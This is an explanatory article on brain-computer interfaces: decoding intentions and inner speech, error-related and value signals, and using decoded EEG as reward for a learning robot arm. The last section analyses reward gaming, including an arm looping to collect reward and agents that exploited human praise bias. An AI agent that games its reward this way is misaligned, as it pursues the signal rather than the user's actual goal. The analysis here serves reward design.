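This finding became famous for the 10 seconds, but accuracy in these early regions reached no more than about 60%, against 50% by guessing, which provides 0.03 bits of information per decision. Soon and colleagues conclude that high-level control areas had begun to prepare the decision. Accuracy at this level could also reflect a slight leaning towards one button, which the person might still overrule. In a press release from the news service idw, the researchers said they did not yet know where the final decision is made, or whether a person can reverse a decision these areas have prepared.

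### When does a decision become final?

A similar but older dispute concerns EEG. When people choose for themselves when to move, the voltage over the middle of their frontal lobes gradually becomes more negative, starting about 2 seconds before the movement, a change called the readiness potential. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet found that it began several hundred milliseconds before his volunteers reported deciding to move, and many people concluded that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding.

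Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, explain the slow build-up differently. They describe the decision of when to move with a running total, x, which changes a little at each moment:

x ← x + (I − k · x) · Δt + noise

I is a weak, constant push that comes from having agreed to move at some point. The term k · x is a leak, which pulls x back down when it is high. Δt is the time step. The person moves when x crosses a threshold.

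Suppose I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, x would rise to 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and stay there, and the person would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.2 until a run of upward changes takes it past 0.3.

To see a readiness potential, researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Every recording ends with x at the threshold, because reaching it triggered the movement. Since x wanders slowly, it is usually already high shortly before then. The average therefore climbs smoothly, even if no single recording contains a steady build-up or anything that could be called a decision 2 seconds earlier.

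Unlike the older view, the model predicts that if researchers interrupt people at unpredictable moments and ask for a quick response, the fastest responses will come when x already happens to be high. In those cases, the EEG should have been drifting negative before the interruption, even though nobody could have been preparing for it. Schurger and colleagues found this drift in a second experiment. On their account, as *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains, the decision to move comes only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report making it.

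*Probing for intentions*, a 2025 study, still describes the meaning of the readiness potential as contested. *The performance of mind*, from 2026, points out that Libet's volunteers had consciously decided to move their fingers before any readiness potential began, since that was the task, and only the exact moment remained open. This seems the most important objection for anyone hoping to decode what people want, because a signal about when a finger will move doesn't reveal what the movement is for.

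In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft, Haynes and colleagues helped answer a version of Haynes's earlier question about reversal by having volunteers play a game against a BCI. The volunteers could press a foot pedal whenever they liked while a light was green, but had to hold back if it turned red. The BCI was set up to detect each volunteer's readiness potential and turn the light red before the press. Volunteers could still cancel the movement if the light changed more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement was due to start. If it changed later than that, they began to move, though some stopped before pressing the pedal all the way down.

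A robot arm that started moving at the first sign of a readiness potential would sometimes carry out movements that its user was about to cancel. If it waited until the user could no longer cancel, it would gain only about a fifth of a second over waiting for the movement itself.

### Sentences in the head

Language can express goals that have no position in space and don't come from a short list. If a person silently thinks "I'd like the tea", a decoder of inner speech might recover the goal in the person's own words.

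Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied four people with implanted electrodes, T12, T15, T16 and T17. A stroke had left T16's speech slow and hard to understand, and T17 could move only his eyes. The participants tried to say seven short words, imagined saying or hearing them, listened to them and read them silently.

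In the parts of the motor cortex most involved in speech, each word produced a similar pattern in all these conditions, but the pattern was weaker when the person wasn't trying to speak. Using signals from one small area in T12, a simple classifier identified 97.9% of the words she tried to say aloud and 72.6% of those she imagined saying, where guessing would get 14.3%. In T16, it identified 92.1% of the words she only heard, so a decoder in this area could pick up words spoken by somebody else in the room.

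T12, T15 and T16 then said whole sentences in their heads, and a decoder displayed them in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, it got 14% to 33% of words wrong. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which only T15 and T16 tried, the error rate was 26% to 54%. T15's decoder for attempted speech had reached 2.5% with a vocabulary of that size. All three participants still preferred inner speech because it took less effort. The researchers had supplied the sentences, so the participants did not have to think of anything they wanted to say.

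A decoder may also pick up inner speech that nobody asked for. Kunz and colleagues had T12 memorize three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in that order. Although their instructions never mentioned words, they could decode the arrows from her speech area while she waited to move, presumably because she was repeating the directions to herself. They could not decode the direction when she had only one arrow to remember, which is easy to do without words, or the sequence when she saw it as a drawing of connected lines. The signal was stronger when they asked her to remember the arrows in words than when she remembered them as a picture. T16 showed a weaker version of the effect.

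T15 and T16 counted coloured shapes on a screen, again without being told to use words. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count. The language model in this analysis could produce only numbers, but it treated each one separately, and the rise did not appear when the researchers ran the same analysis on ordinary imagined sentences. With the usual large vocabulary, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 numbers per count for T15 and 2 for T16.

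The researchers also tried more open prompts, such as "think about your favorite quote from a movie". The decoder produced more words after prompts about language than after an instruction to clear the mind, but most of its output was gibberish. No one has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free thought in this way.

A decoder trained only on attempted speech still recognised inner speech better than chance, so a speech implant could in principle display words that its user meant to keep private. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards:

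- They trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. This works because trying to speak shifts the average activity in a way that imagining does not. In tests on recorded data, the decoder ignored inner speech and handled attempted speech as well as before.
- They kept an inner-speech decoder locked until the user silently said a keyword. In live tests with T12, the system was right about whether she had said it 98.75% of the time, or all but one time in 80.

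These safeguards separate the words a person wants to output from the words they don't, but they don't show whether the person means the words. Someone who silently recites a line from a film has no plan to act on it, but even a perfect transcript would read the same as if they were expressing a wish.

### Stories and remembered films

Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tried to decode meaning instead of sounds. In 2023 they reported on three volunteers who had each listened to about 16 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers fitted a model that predicted each person's brain activity from the meaning of the words. To decode a new recording, a language model generated possible continuations of the text, the first model predicted the brain activity each would cause, and the system kept the continuations whose predicted activity best matched the real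 scan. This approach suits fMRI because the slow blood signal blends the responses to many words.

At best, the decoder produced a paraphrase. When a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The topic is right, but the decoder changed "I" to "she" and replaced not having a licence with not having started to learn. A listener might forgive both errors in a story, but an instruction to a robot has to be right about who should do what.

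The decoder also worked, though less accurately, when the volunteers told a short story in their heads or watched silent films. When Tang's group asked them to count, name animals or tell themselves a different story while one was playing, they easily prevented the decoder from recovering the story they heard. A decoder fitted to one person did hardly better than chance on another.

In 2025 Tang and Alexander Huth lowered that last barrier. They adapted existing decoders to new people with about an hour of scanning, during which those people could watch silent films instead of listening to stories. The method could help people who can no longer understand speech, although they would still have to lie in a scanner and pay attention.

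Tomoyasu Horikawa's "mind captioning", also from 2025, turns brain activity into written descriptions of videos. Six volunteers watched short clips in an fMRI scanner and later recalled some of them. Decoders translated their brain activity into the numerical features that a language model uses to represent a caption's meaning. A second program started from meaningless text and replaced words, keeping the changes that brought the text's features closer to the decoded ones. The descriptions identified the right clip among 100 candidates about half the time when people were watching, and less often when they were remembering. The descriptions remained informative when Horikawa left out the brain's language areas, so the method does not depend on inner speech.

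In both lines of work, the researchers told people what to hear, watch or remember. The decoders recovered what people had in mind, but that doesn't show whether they wanted it to happen. A person can picture a house fire because they fear one, remember one, or were asked to picture one.

### Why goals are harder to decode than movements

Ignacio Saez, who directs a human neurophysiology laboratory at Mount Sinai in New York, argues in a 2026 review that BCIs for cognition need fundamentally different methods from BCIs for movement, Neuroscience News reports. Cognition draws on many brain regions at once, and the same brain activity can mean different things in different contexts.

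Surgeons know roughly where to put electrodes to decode hand movements, but goals have no single location in the brain. *Intention Concepts and Brain-Machine Interfacing*, a 2012 review, found activity related to intentions across the frontal, parietal and even temporal lobes. An implant covers only a tiny part of these areas, while fMRI covers all of them but is slow and coarse.

The experiments above illustrate the problem with context. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the best region for decoding the choice during the delay became useless once the volunteers began to calculate, and the choice could be decoded from a region further back instead, even though their goal had not changed. A decoder fitted to the delay would have failed just as the person started to act. In T16's speech area, a strong pattern for a word could mean that she was trying to say it or that she had just heard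 it.

Labels are also scarcer. When someone steers a cursor, the target provides a new label every fraction of a second. In the experiment by Soon and colleagues, volunteers took an average of 21.6 seconds to press a button once. Outside the laboratory, there may be no button press to show what the person wanted, and asking them afterwards is reliable only if they remember it correctly and haven't changed their mind.

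Mistakes about the goal are also harder to correct. A user who sees a cursor drift can steer it back immediately, but if a robot acts on the wrong goal, the user may not notice until it brings the wrong cup.

*Moving intentions from brains to machines* (2026) proposes designing BCIs around the purpose of an action. It builds on ideomotor theory, which holds that people produce voluntary actions by imagining their sensory effects. On this view, wanting the tea involves some anticipation of its warmth and taste, and a decoder of sensory experience might detect that anticipation. So far, this is only a proposal for a research programme. Horikawa's results make it more plausible that a decoder could describe an imagined scene, but it would still need to distinguish effects the person intends from those they are only imagining. Value signals might help, though *Using economic value signals from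 primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications* notes that very few studies have used such abstract signals in BCIs.

### What better sensors would not fix

A decoder can only choose among the options it was built with. Suppose those options are tea, coffee and water, all equally likely beforehand, but the woman using it wants someone to open the window. Her brain activity fits none of the drinks well, so the decoder gives it a probability of 0.002 under "tea" and 0.001 under each of the others. It then divides each number by their sum, 0.004, and reports tea with a probability of 50% despite the poor fit. "Open the window" isn't on the list, so it has a prior probability of zero, which no brain signal can raise.

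A "none of these" option helps if the designers have good examples of it. Kunz and colleagues did, because they could record inner speech and label it as silence, but nobody can record examples of everything else a person might want. Decoders that output text can produce far more options, but their language models bias the output against unusual wishes.

A decoder also cannot report an outcome that the person has not represented. If the woman has not thought about where the arm should put the cup down, her brain does not yet contain an answer. A machine can predict what she would choose, perhaps very well, but the prediction comes from its model of her, and she may disagree with it. Failing to find a thought in one brain area does not show that the thought is absent. When T12 memorised the line drawing, the researchers found no trace of the directions in her speech area, though she must have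 held them somewhere.

Plans are even harder to decode because they include things that may never happen. The woman wants the tea unless it has gone cold, and she would rather wait than have the arm reach across her laptop. While the tea is hot and the laptop is in its bag, she has no reason to think about either condition, so a recording made then is unlikely to contain them. Even ten yes-or-no conditions would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, and a decoder would need labelled examples to tell them apart.

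Trade-offs raise the same difficulty. Musallam's decoder could detect whether a monkey expected the better or the worse reward, but each session varied only the drink's type, only its size or only its probability. The decoder therefore could not learn how much certainty a monkey would give up for a bigger drink. Measuring that requires offering the monkey a choice between a more certain drink and a bigger one.

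People who can use language can convey all this more easily in words. "Tea, unless it has gone cold, and don't reach across the laptop" is twelve words long. At his usual 56 words per minute, T15 could produce it in about 13 seconds by trying to say it, and he could check on the screen whether the decoded text was correct.

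## Which brain signals show approval or disapproval?

When the robot arm reaches for the coffee, the woman's EEG shows an error-related potential. But the voltage can change in much the same way when the arm merely surprises her, so it is hard to tell whether the signal means disapproval.

### What an error looks like in the EEG

Most research on error signals began in the early 1990s, when several groups recorded the EEG of volunteers who had to press buttons as fast as they could and often pressed the wrong one. The voltage over the front and middle of the scalp dips 50 to 100 milliseconds after such a mistake, according to *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014). This dip, called the error-related negativity, varies in size with the importance of the error. A positive wave then appears further back on the scalp, and researchers have linked it to awareness of the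 error.

Background EEG usually hides the response to any single event. To make the response visible, researchers average the recordings from many errors and subtract the average of the recordings from many correct actions.

A machine's mistakes can produce error signals in the brain of the person using it. In *Error-Related EEG Potentials Generated During Simulated Brain–Computer Interaction* (Ferrez and Millán, 2008), five volunteers tried to move a cursor to a target two or three steps away by pressing the left or right key. The cursor moved one second after each press, and 20% of the time it went the wrong way. Because the volunteers used keys instead of a brain–computer interface, the researchers knew that these mistakes came from the machine. The wrong moves produced a positive peak in the EEG after 200 milliseconds, a negative peak after 250, a second positive peak after 320 and a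 broad negative peak after 450.

The researchers then used software to estimate that the signal came from the anterior cingulate cortex and the pre-supplementary motor area, which lie close together on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. This estimate depends on the software's assumptions, because many different patterns of brain activity can produce the same voltages on the scalp. However, according to Chavarriaga and colleagues, fMRI studies and recordings from inside the skull also point to the anterior cingulate.

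*Error-related potentials* (Pires, Castelo-Branco and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds of ErrP by how the person comes to perceive the error. The timings in the table come from Ferrez and Millán; Chavarriaga and colleagues; and *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022).

| Kind of ErrP | What happens | Typical peaks |
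|---|---|---|
| Response | The person makes a mistake and notices it | Negative at 50–100 ms, positive at 200–500 ms |
| Feedback | The person learns from feedback that their choice was wrong | Negative at about 250 ms |
| Interaction | The interface misreads the person's command | Positive at 200 ms, negative at 250 ms, positive at 320 ms, negative at 450 ms |
| Observation | The person watches someone else or a machine make a mistake | For a cursor: positive at 200 ms, negative at 260 ms, positive at 330 ms. For a robot: positive at 300 ms, negative at 400 ms |

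These timings are only a guide. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues count seven kinds of ErrP in the literature and could not find a fixed waveform for any of them, because the peaks differ even between similar experiments. The 2025 study *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning* found the first three interaction peaks at 200, 252 and 348 milliseconds, but no clearly visible late negative peak.

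### Detecting a single error

To respond to a single mistake, a machine has to recognise the brain's response to that mistake without averaging over hundreds of them. Ferrez and Millán trained a classifier on one day's recordings and tested it on recordings made about three months later. It correctly identified 79% of the wrong moves and 84% of the correct ones.

The volunteers in that experiment gave the commands. In Chavarriaga and Millán (2010), *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, volunteers only watched a device that acted by itself, and the decoder recognised 75.8% of the device's errors and 63.2% of its correct actions. The signals were stable over periods of 50 to more than 600 days. According to the 2014 review, ErrPs tend to be smaller when people only monitor a device. This is a drawback for teaching machines with ErrPs, because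 the appeal of the method is that the person only has to watch.

Naturally occurring errors can be even harder to detect. The same review describes an experiment where nine people typed numbers that a computer dictated. They mistyped between 0.4% and 3.6% of the numbers, which left few examples for fitting a decoder. The decoder caught 69% of the errors but also flagged nearly half of the correct keystrokes.

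Some recent results look much better. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, had 12 people watch an agent move through a maze, where arrows showed which way it should turn. Their best decoder was 81.7% accurate when people saw only the picture. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when a tone and a vibration also correctly indicated whether the agent had followed the arrow. It was 82.1% with the picture and a misleading tone.

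The decoder behind these figures may partly have learned to detect button presses rather than errors. The volunteers pressed a button whenever they noticed an error, and pressing a button produces its own brain activity. The researchers took the error recordings from the time around the press, but took the recordings of correct moves from the time around the agent's arrival at the junction. A device that relied on such a decoder might do worse if its user kept still.

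Wyman and Hirshfield (2026), in *ERP-XTTN*, used only three electrodes and tested decoders on people whose data they had not used for fitting. Their decoder compares each recording with template waveforms averaged from other people's recordings. Its AUC was on average 0.025 below that of the best competing method in each test, a small loss given that people can inspect its decisions. Its false alarms resembled real detections more closely than correctly dismissed trials did. This is only weak evidence that people sometimes produce an error-like response when nothing has gone wrong, because a decoder that matches templates will tend to flag recordings that resemble them.

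People also have to notice an error before they can object to it. In *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, a 2026 study, the computer rotated a cursor's path by 3, 6, 9 or 12 degrees, and the researchers labelled all these trials as containing an ErrP. If someone missed a 3-degree rotation, the label would be wrong even though the cursor had moved off course.

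### Error or surprise?

If a person hears a series of low tones with an occasional high one, each high tone produces a negative peak after about 200 milliseconds and a positive peak after about 300, even though nobody has made a mistake. Machine errors are also rare in most experiments, so an ErrP could just be the brain's usual response to a rare event.

To test whether the peaks appear only because errors are rare, Ferrez and Millán repeated their experiment with the cursor going the wrong way 50% of the time. The peaks came at the same times and were only slightly smaller, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. Chavarriaga and Millán got a similar result with an error rate of 40%.

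Surprise is more than rarity, though. One way to measure it is the prediction error,

δ = r − V

where r is the value of what happened and V is the value the person expected on average. Suppose a correct move is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. At an error rate of 20%, V is 0.8, so a wrong move gives δ = −0.8 and a correct one gives δ = +0.2. At 50%, the two values are −0.5 and +0.5. If the brain responded only to the size of δ and ignored its sign, right and wrong moves would produce the same response at 50%, and subtracting one average from the other would leave nothing. Ferrez and Millán still found a clear difference.

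This argument assumes that the volunteers based their expectations on the error rate. But they had just pressed the left key, so they may have expected the cursor to go left every time, regardless of what it had done before. In that case a wrong move would always surprise them more than a correct one. Settling the question requires events that are both surprising and good, which the cursor experiments did not include.

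Researchers have studied good surprises mostly in gambling and learning tasks, where people see whether they have won or lost, or answered correctly. They focus on the feedback-related negativity (FRN), the dip about 250 milliseconds after feedback. According to one theory, the FRN reflects the sign of the prediction error and is larger when an outcome is worse than expected. A rival theory holds that the anterior cingulate responds to any violated expectation, good or bad. In *Neural Activities Underlying the Feedback Express Salience Prediction Errors*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2016) tested both theories using money and painful electric shocks, and their results favoured the second.

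The evidence on the FRN is mixed:

- In *Emotional State and Feedback-Related Negativity Induced by Positive, Negative, and Combined Reinforcement* (2021), the FRN was larger after "wrong" than after "correct", and also larger after unexpected feedback than after expected feedback. The difference between wrong and correct was the stronger effect.
- In *Differential effects of social feedback valence and self-relevance on brain responses* (2025), people received judgements about themselves from others. Unexpected judgements increased the FRN, but it did not distinguish judgements that were better than expected from those that were worse.
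- *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error* (2014) found a more negative response when people missed out on a win, but also when they escaped a loss. The second is good news.
- In *Valence and magnitude ambiguity in feedback processing* (2017), the average voltage was 5.2 microvolts after good outcomes and 3.2 after bad ones. When the feedback did not reveal whether the outcome was good or bad, it was 2.9, which did not differ significantly from the value for bad outcomes.

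Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the dip. *The impact of emotional feedback in learning easy and difficult tasks*, another 2025 study, notes that the average voltage in a fixed window tends to distinguish good from bad outcomes, while the height difference between neighbouring peaks tends to reflect how unexpected the outcome was. This does not explain all of the disagreement, because the 2021 study used peak heights and still found a strong difference between right and wrong. The task also matters. *Electrophysiological Response to the Informative Value of Feedback* (2018) cites experiments that played down the difference between good and bad feedback and found that the FRN then followed only people's expectations.

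So the averages differ between pleasant and unpleasant surprises in some tasks, but not reliably enough to treat every ErrP as disapproval. If the arm unexpectedly brought the woman a biscuit with her tea, an error decoder might well report a mistake even if she was pleased. In the decoding experiments above, every surprising move was also wrong, so their accuracy figures don't show how a decoder would respond to a welcome surprise.

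Evaluative signals may also be harder to use when a machine fails often. Suppose the arm succeeds one time in ten, so that V is 0.1. A failure then gives δ = −0.1 and a success gives δ = +0.9. If the brain responds to the size of the surprise, the decoder will flag the successes. If it responds only to bad surprises, the failures will produce little response. *Relative Changes from Prior Reward Contingencies Can Constrain Brain Correlates* (2013) gives some support to the second possibility, because wins and losses produced clearly different responses only in people who expected a good outcome. An evaluative signal might therefore be weakest early in training, when the machine has the most to learn.

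Surprise has some use as a measure of what people think of a robot. In one experiment in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues, participants preferred a robot arm that moved more predictably, and that arm also produced weaker error responses. People often dislike being surprised by machines, and a designer who only wants to avoid startling the user may not need to know which surprises are pleasant.

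### Signals of value

An ErrP at best indicates that something went wrong. To learn what someone likes, a machine would need a signal that is stronger for better outcomes. The main candidates are signals from the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. *The benefits of negative yet informative feedback* (2018) describes positive feedback as activating the ventral striatum and a neighbouring part of the frontal lobes, and negative feedback as activating other regions, including part of the anterior cingulate.

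Choosing between a cup of tea and ten minutes of sleep requires some way to compare them. According to the common currency hypothesis, the brain does this by putting the value of different things on a single scale. In 2009 Vikram Chib and colleagues offered people food, money and trinkets while scanning their brains with fMRI. For all three, the same part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to whatever a person valued more.

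In 2007, Brian Knutson and colleagues used such signals to predict what people would buy. Twenty-six people in an fMRI scanner saw a product, then its price, and then decided whether to buy it with money the researchers had given them. Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, rose when people saw products they liked. When the price was too high, activity rose in the insula, a region associated with unpleasant feelings, and fell in the medial prefrontal cortex. These changes came before the decision, and the researchers could predict purchases from them alone with about 60% accuracy. People's ratings of the products predicted purchases much better, and adding the brain data to the ratings improved the predictions only slightly.

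Knutson's volunteers knew they were about to choose. In 2014, Alec Smith, Douglas Bernheim, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel tested whether brain responses can reveal preferences when people have no choice to make. Their volunteers looked at pictures of snacks in the scanner and only later chose between pairs of them. The researchers fitted a model that related the earlier responses to some of the choices, then used it to predict choices about new snacks and by new groups of people. They concluded that the predictions were accurate enough to show the approach is feasible. This method is closer to what a machine would need to learn preferences from a passive observer. However, the model still needed real choices as labels, and those choices were between snacks, which are much easier to value at a glance than the consequences of most actions.

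### Wanting and liking

Even a perfect reading of the reward system might not show what is good for a person, or what they enjoy. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward or a reminder of it, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, but experiments can separate them.

Rats that have lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger used in the reward system, will starve unless someone feeds them. But when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they lick their lips like any other rat, so they still like sweet food even though they no longer want it. Mice with unusually high dopamine levels work harder for something sweet but show no sign of enjoying it more. Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction similarly, as wanting that grows while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

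Suppose the robot arm learns to offer whatever produces the strongest response in the woman's ventral striatum. If that response mainly reflects wanting, the arm may keep offering crisps because the sight of the packet makes her want another, even after she has stopped enjoying them. An arm that maximised liking might never bring her a bitter medicine that she has decided to take. Her decision is a considered desire, which Berridge distinguishes from both wanting and liking.

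It would be difficult to tell whether a machine was measuring liking or wanting. In rats, the spots in the nucleus accumbens where stimulation increases liking are only about a cubic millimetre each, and the tissue around them affects only wanting. An fMRI scanner with a resolution of a few millimetres will probably combine signals from both.

People often seek out unpleasant feedback and benefit from it, according to the 2018 paper on negative feedback. A tutoring program that avoided causing any unpleasant reaction, for example, would never tell a student that an answer was wrong.

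### From activity back to a state of mind

Most imaging experiments put people in a known state and measure what the brain does. Using a brain signal as feedback requires inferring the state from the activity instead. Russell Poldrack named this "reverse inference" in a 2006 paper and warned that it is weak when many states activate the same region.

Suppose a region is active in 80% of the trials in which a person disapproves of what a machine did, and in 40% of all other trials. The person disapproves in 20% of trials. When the region is active, the probability of disapproval is

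(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.48 = 1/3

Suppose a person disapproves in 20% of trials, and a brain region is active in 80% of those trials and 40% of the others. Seeing the activity should raise the estimated probability of disapproval from 20% to 33%, so disapproval is still less likely than not. If the region were active in only 10% of the other trials, the probability would rise to 67%. Finding a region that responds to little besides disapproval therefore helps more than finding one that responds more strongly to it.

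Poldrack used a database of published imaging experiments to estimate how strongly activity in Broca's area suggests that a person is processing language. The activity raised the probability from an assumed 50% to 69%, a modest gain for one of the brain's best-known language regions.

The 2014 paper on "more or less" prediction error points out that researchers studying unfair offers have inferred from a more negative FRN that a person valued the offer less. That inference is unsafe if escaping a loss also makes the FRN more negative.

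A better decoder would not solve this problem by itself. Even if it detected the activity perfectly, disapproval would be only one of several possible causes, whereas the false alarms discussed earlier came from decoders that misread the EEG. Training on whole patterns of activity can help, because two states that activate the same region may do so in different patterns. But if the "other" examples in the training data all came from people calmly watching a correct move, nobody knows how the decoder will label amusement, confusion or the response to a sudden noise.

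### Reward signals in other places

People with a motor implant may not need extra electrodes to detect approval or disapproval. In 2015 Brandi Marsh, Joseph Francis and colleagues reported that many neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys fired differently depending on whether a reward was coming, even when the monkeys only watched a cursor move. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* (2026) draws on recordings from four people with spinal cord injuries and uses activity that precedes a cursor error to dampen the error. This could make a cursor steadier, but activity that comes before an error can't be the person's judgment of it. In both cases, a decoder would have to separate these signals from the movement commands that the same neurons carry.

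fNIRS offers a way to record from the prefrontal cortex without surgery or a scanner. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, recruited 25 people to watch or control a simulated robot arm, a spacecraft landing on the moon, or the video game Flappy Bird. Classifiers had to tell from the fNIRS signal whether the agent was performing well. They reached an average F1 score of 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with three. The F1 score combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct, and is high only if both are. Fitting the models with a little data from each new person improved the scores.

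The signal lagged by 5 to 7 seconds, so it is better suited to detecting a period of poor performance than a single wrong move. The labels were also based on the agent's behavior rather than the volunteers' opinions of it, so a volunteer who enjoyed seeing the agent crash would have received the same labels as one who disliked it. The worst robot arm moved abruptly and sometimes threw the block it was carrying, so the classifier may have detected the effort of following jerky movements rather than disapproval.

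The table compares the signals as sources of feedback for a machine.

| Signal | What it tracks | Delay | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ErrP after a person's own mistake | The person's detection of the mistake | 50–100 ms for the first peak | Brain activity from the movement itself |
| ErrP after a machine's mistake | A difference between what the machine did and what the person expected | 200–450 ms | Surprise |
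| FRN | An outcome that is worse than expected, or just unexpected | About 250 ms | Pleasant surprises and unclear outcomes |
| fMRI of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum | How much a person values something | Peaks after 3–6 s | Wanting mixed with liking |
| Reward-related firing in the motor cortex | Whether a reward is coming | Well under a second | Movement commands in the same neurons |
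| Prefrontal fNIRS | How well an agent is performing | 5–7 s | Attention and mental effort |

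## How is a brain signal turned into reward for a learning agent?

In this example, the robot arm moves over a table divided into a 5-by-5 grid of squares. In the middle row, the tea is on the leftmost square and the coffee is on the rightmost. The arm starts beside the coffee, three squares from the tea, and moves one square left, right, up or down at each step. An episode ends when it reaches a cup. The woman wants the tea, and after every step a decoder classifies her EEG as showing an error response or not.

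In the simplest design, this report replaces the reward:

r = h, where h is −1 if the decoder reports an error and 0 if it doesn't

The designer has to decide what a missing error-related potential (ErrP) means. Poole and Lee explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) that it can count as no feedback or as approval. Most of the reward functions that Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues list treat it as approval. They give +1 when the decoder finds no error, and −1, −0.25 or 0 when it finds one. But the decoder will probably also find no error if the person watching is looking away, so the agent can be rewarded for mistakes that person never saw.

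### What noise does to the reward

Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, recorded EEG from 12 people watching an agent in a maze. On average, their decoder recognised 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones. If the agent receives a reward of −1 whenever the decoder detects an error, its expected reward is −0.73 for a wrong move and, because of false alarms, −0.30 for a correct one. The difference is 0.43, compared with 1 for a perfect decoder.

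A smaller gap takes more observations to detect. If the arm tries a wrong step and a correct step n times each and averages the rewards, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.73 × 0.27 + 0.30 × 0.70) / n] = √(0.407 / n)

With nine observations of each step, the standard error of the gap is 0.21. The gap is about twice that, so the arm has roughly a 2% chance of ranking the two steps in the wrong order. Showing each of the four possible moves on 25 squares nine times would take 900 observations. At one move every 1.5 seconds, the pace in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the woman would have to watch for more than 22 minutes without a break.

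Q-learning with a fixed learning rate α never becomes more precise than this, because it gives older rewards less and less weight. For a single step, its estimate is only as precise as an average of (2 − α) / α rewards, which is also nine for the α of 0.2 in the earlier example.

The average doesn't show how widely people differ. The table applies the same calculation to the volunteers who had the largest and smallest gaps in the maze experiment.

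| Person watching | Wrong moves recognised | Correct moves recognised | Gap in expected reward | Observations of each move needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap | 80% | 85% | 0.65 | 3 |
| Average | 73% | 70% | 0.43 | 9 |
| Smallest gap | 60% | 56% | 0.16 | 76 |

### False alarms and the length of an episode

The false alarms also have an effect that more data won't remove. Even a correct step receives an average reward of −0.30. Fetching the tea takes three correct steps, for a total of −0.90, while grabbing the coffee takes one wrong step, for a total of −0.73. An arm that maximises total reward will therefore learn to grab the coffee, although it has correctly learned that each step towards the tea is better than a step towards the coffee.

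Rewarding the absence of an error creates the opposite problem. With +1 for no error and 0 for an error, a correct step earns 0.70 on average and a wrong one 0.27. An arm next to the tea could earn 0.70 by picking it up, or 0.97 by stepping away and back, and it could repeat that round trip indefinitely. A perfect decoder would not prevent this, because each round trip would still earn 1.

Something similar has happened with deliberate human feedback. People tend to give more praise than criticism, and Poole and Lee describe experiments by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which agents exploited this in tasks that ended at the goal. The agents behaved better when the task continued after the goal. If the arm on the table returned to its starting square after each cup and continued, fetching the tea would earn 0.70 per step in the long run, compared with 0.49 for stepping back and forth. With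 the penalty of −1 for errors, the tea would average −0.30 per step and the coffee −0.73, so the tea would again be the better choice.

A designer who knows the decoder's error rates can also correct the reward directly:

r = (h + 0.30) / 0.43

With the correction, a reported error gives a reward of −1.63 and no report gives +0.70. Correct steps then average 0 and wrong steps average −1, as they would with a perfect decoder. The correction doesn't reduce the noise, so the arm still needs nine observations of each step. The correction also fails if the decoder's error rates drift.

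### When noise becomes bias

A noisy reward is still higher on average for correct steps than for wrong ones, as long as the decoder reports errors more often after wrong steps. But suppose it detects only 30% of wrong steps and raises false alarms after 40% of correct ones. If each reported error gives a reward of −1 and anything else gives 0, the expected reward is −0.30 for a wrong step and −0.40 for a correct one, so the wrong step looks better.

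More data make this worse. After nine observations of each step, the arm would have roughly a two-in-three chance of choosing the wrong one. That chance rises to about 93% after 100 observations and over 99% after 400. The learning curve would still look reassuring, because the arm's behaviour would settle and the decoded reward would rise.

A decoder can be accurate on average and still be biased in particular situations. If it responds to surprise, it may flag a correct step that the woman didn't expect, such as a clever shortcut, as an error every time the arm takes it. Milder biases are probably common. Xu and colleagues found that their decoder recognised 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed still. An agent trained on this decoder's output would, on average, be penalised slightly less for wrongly staying still than for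 moving to a wrong square.

### Adding the signal to a task reward

Many tasks already have a reward of their own, and the brain signal can be added to it with a weight β:

r′ = r + βh

Suppose the task reward is +10 for reaching the tea and −1 for every step, and the woman's laptop lies on the two squares between the arm and the tea. The straight route takes three steps and earns 7, while going round the laptop takes five steps and earns 5. If the woman reacts to each of the two steps over the laptop, and the decoder makes no mistakes, the straight route earns 7 − 2β. The arm will go round if β is greater than 1.

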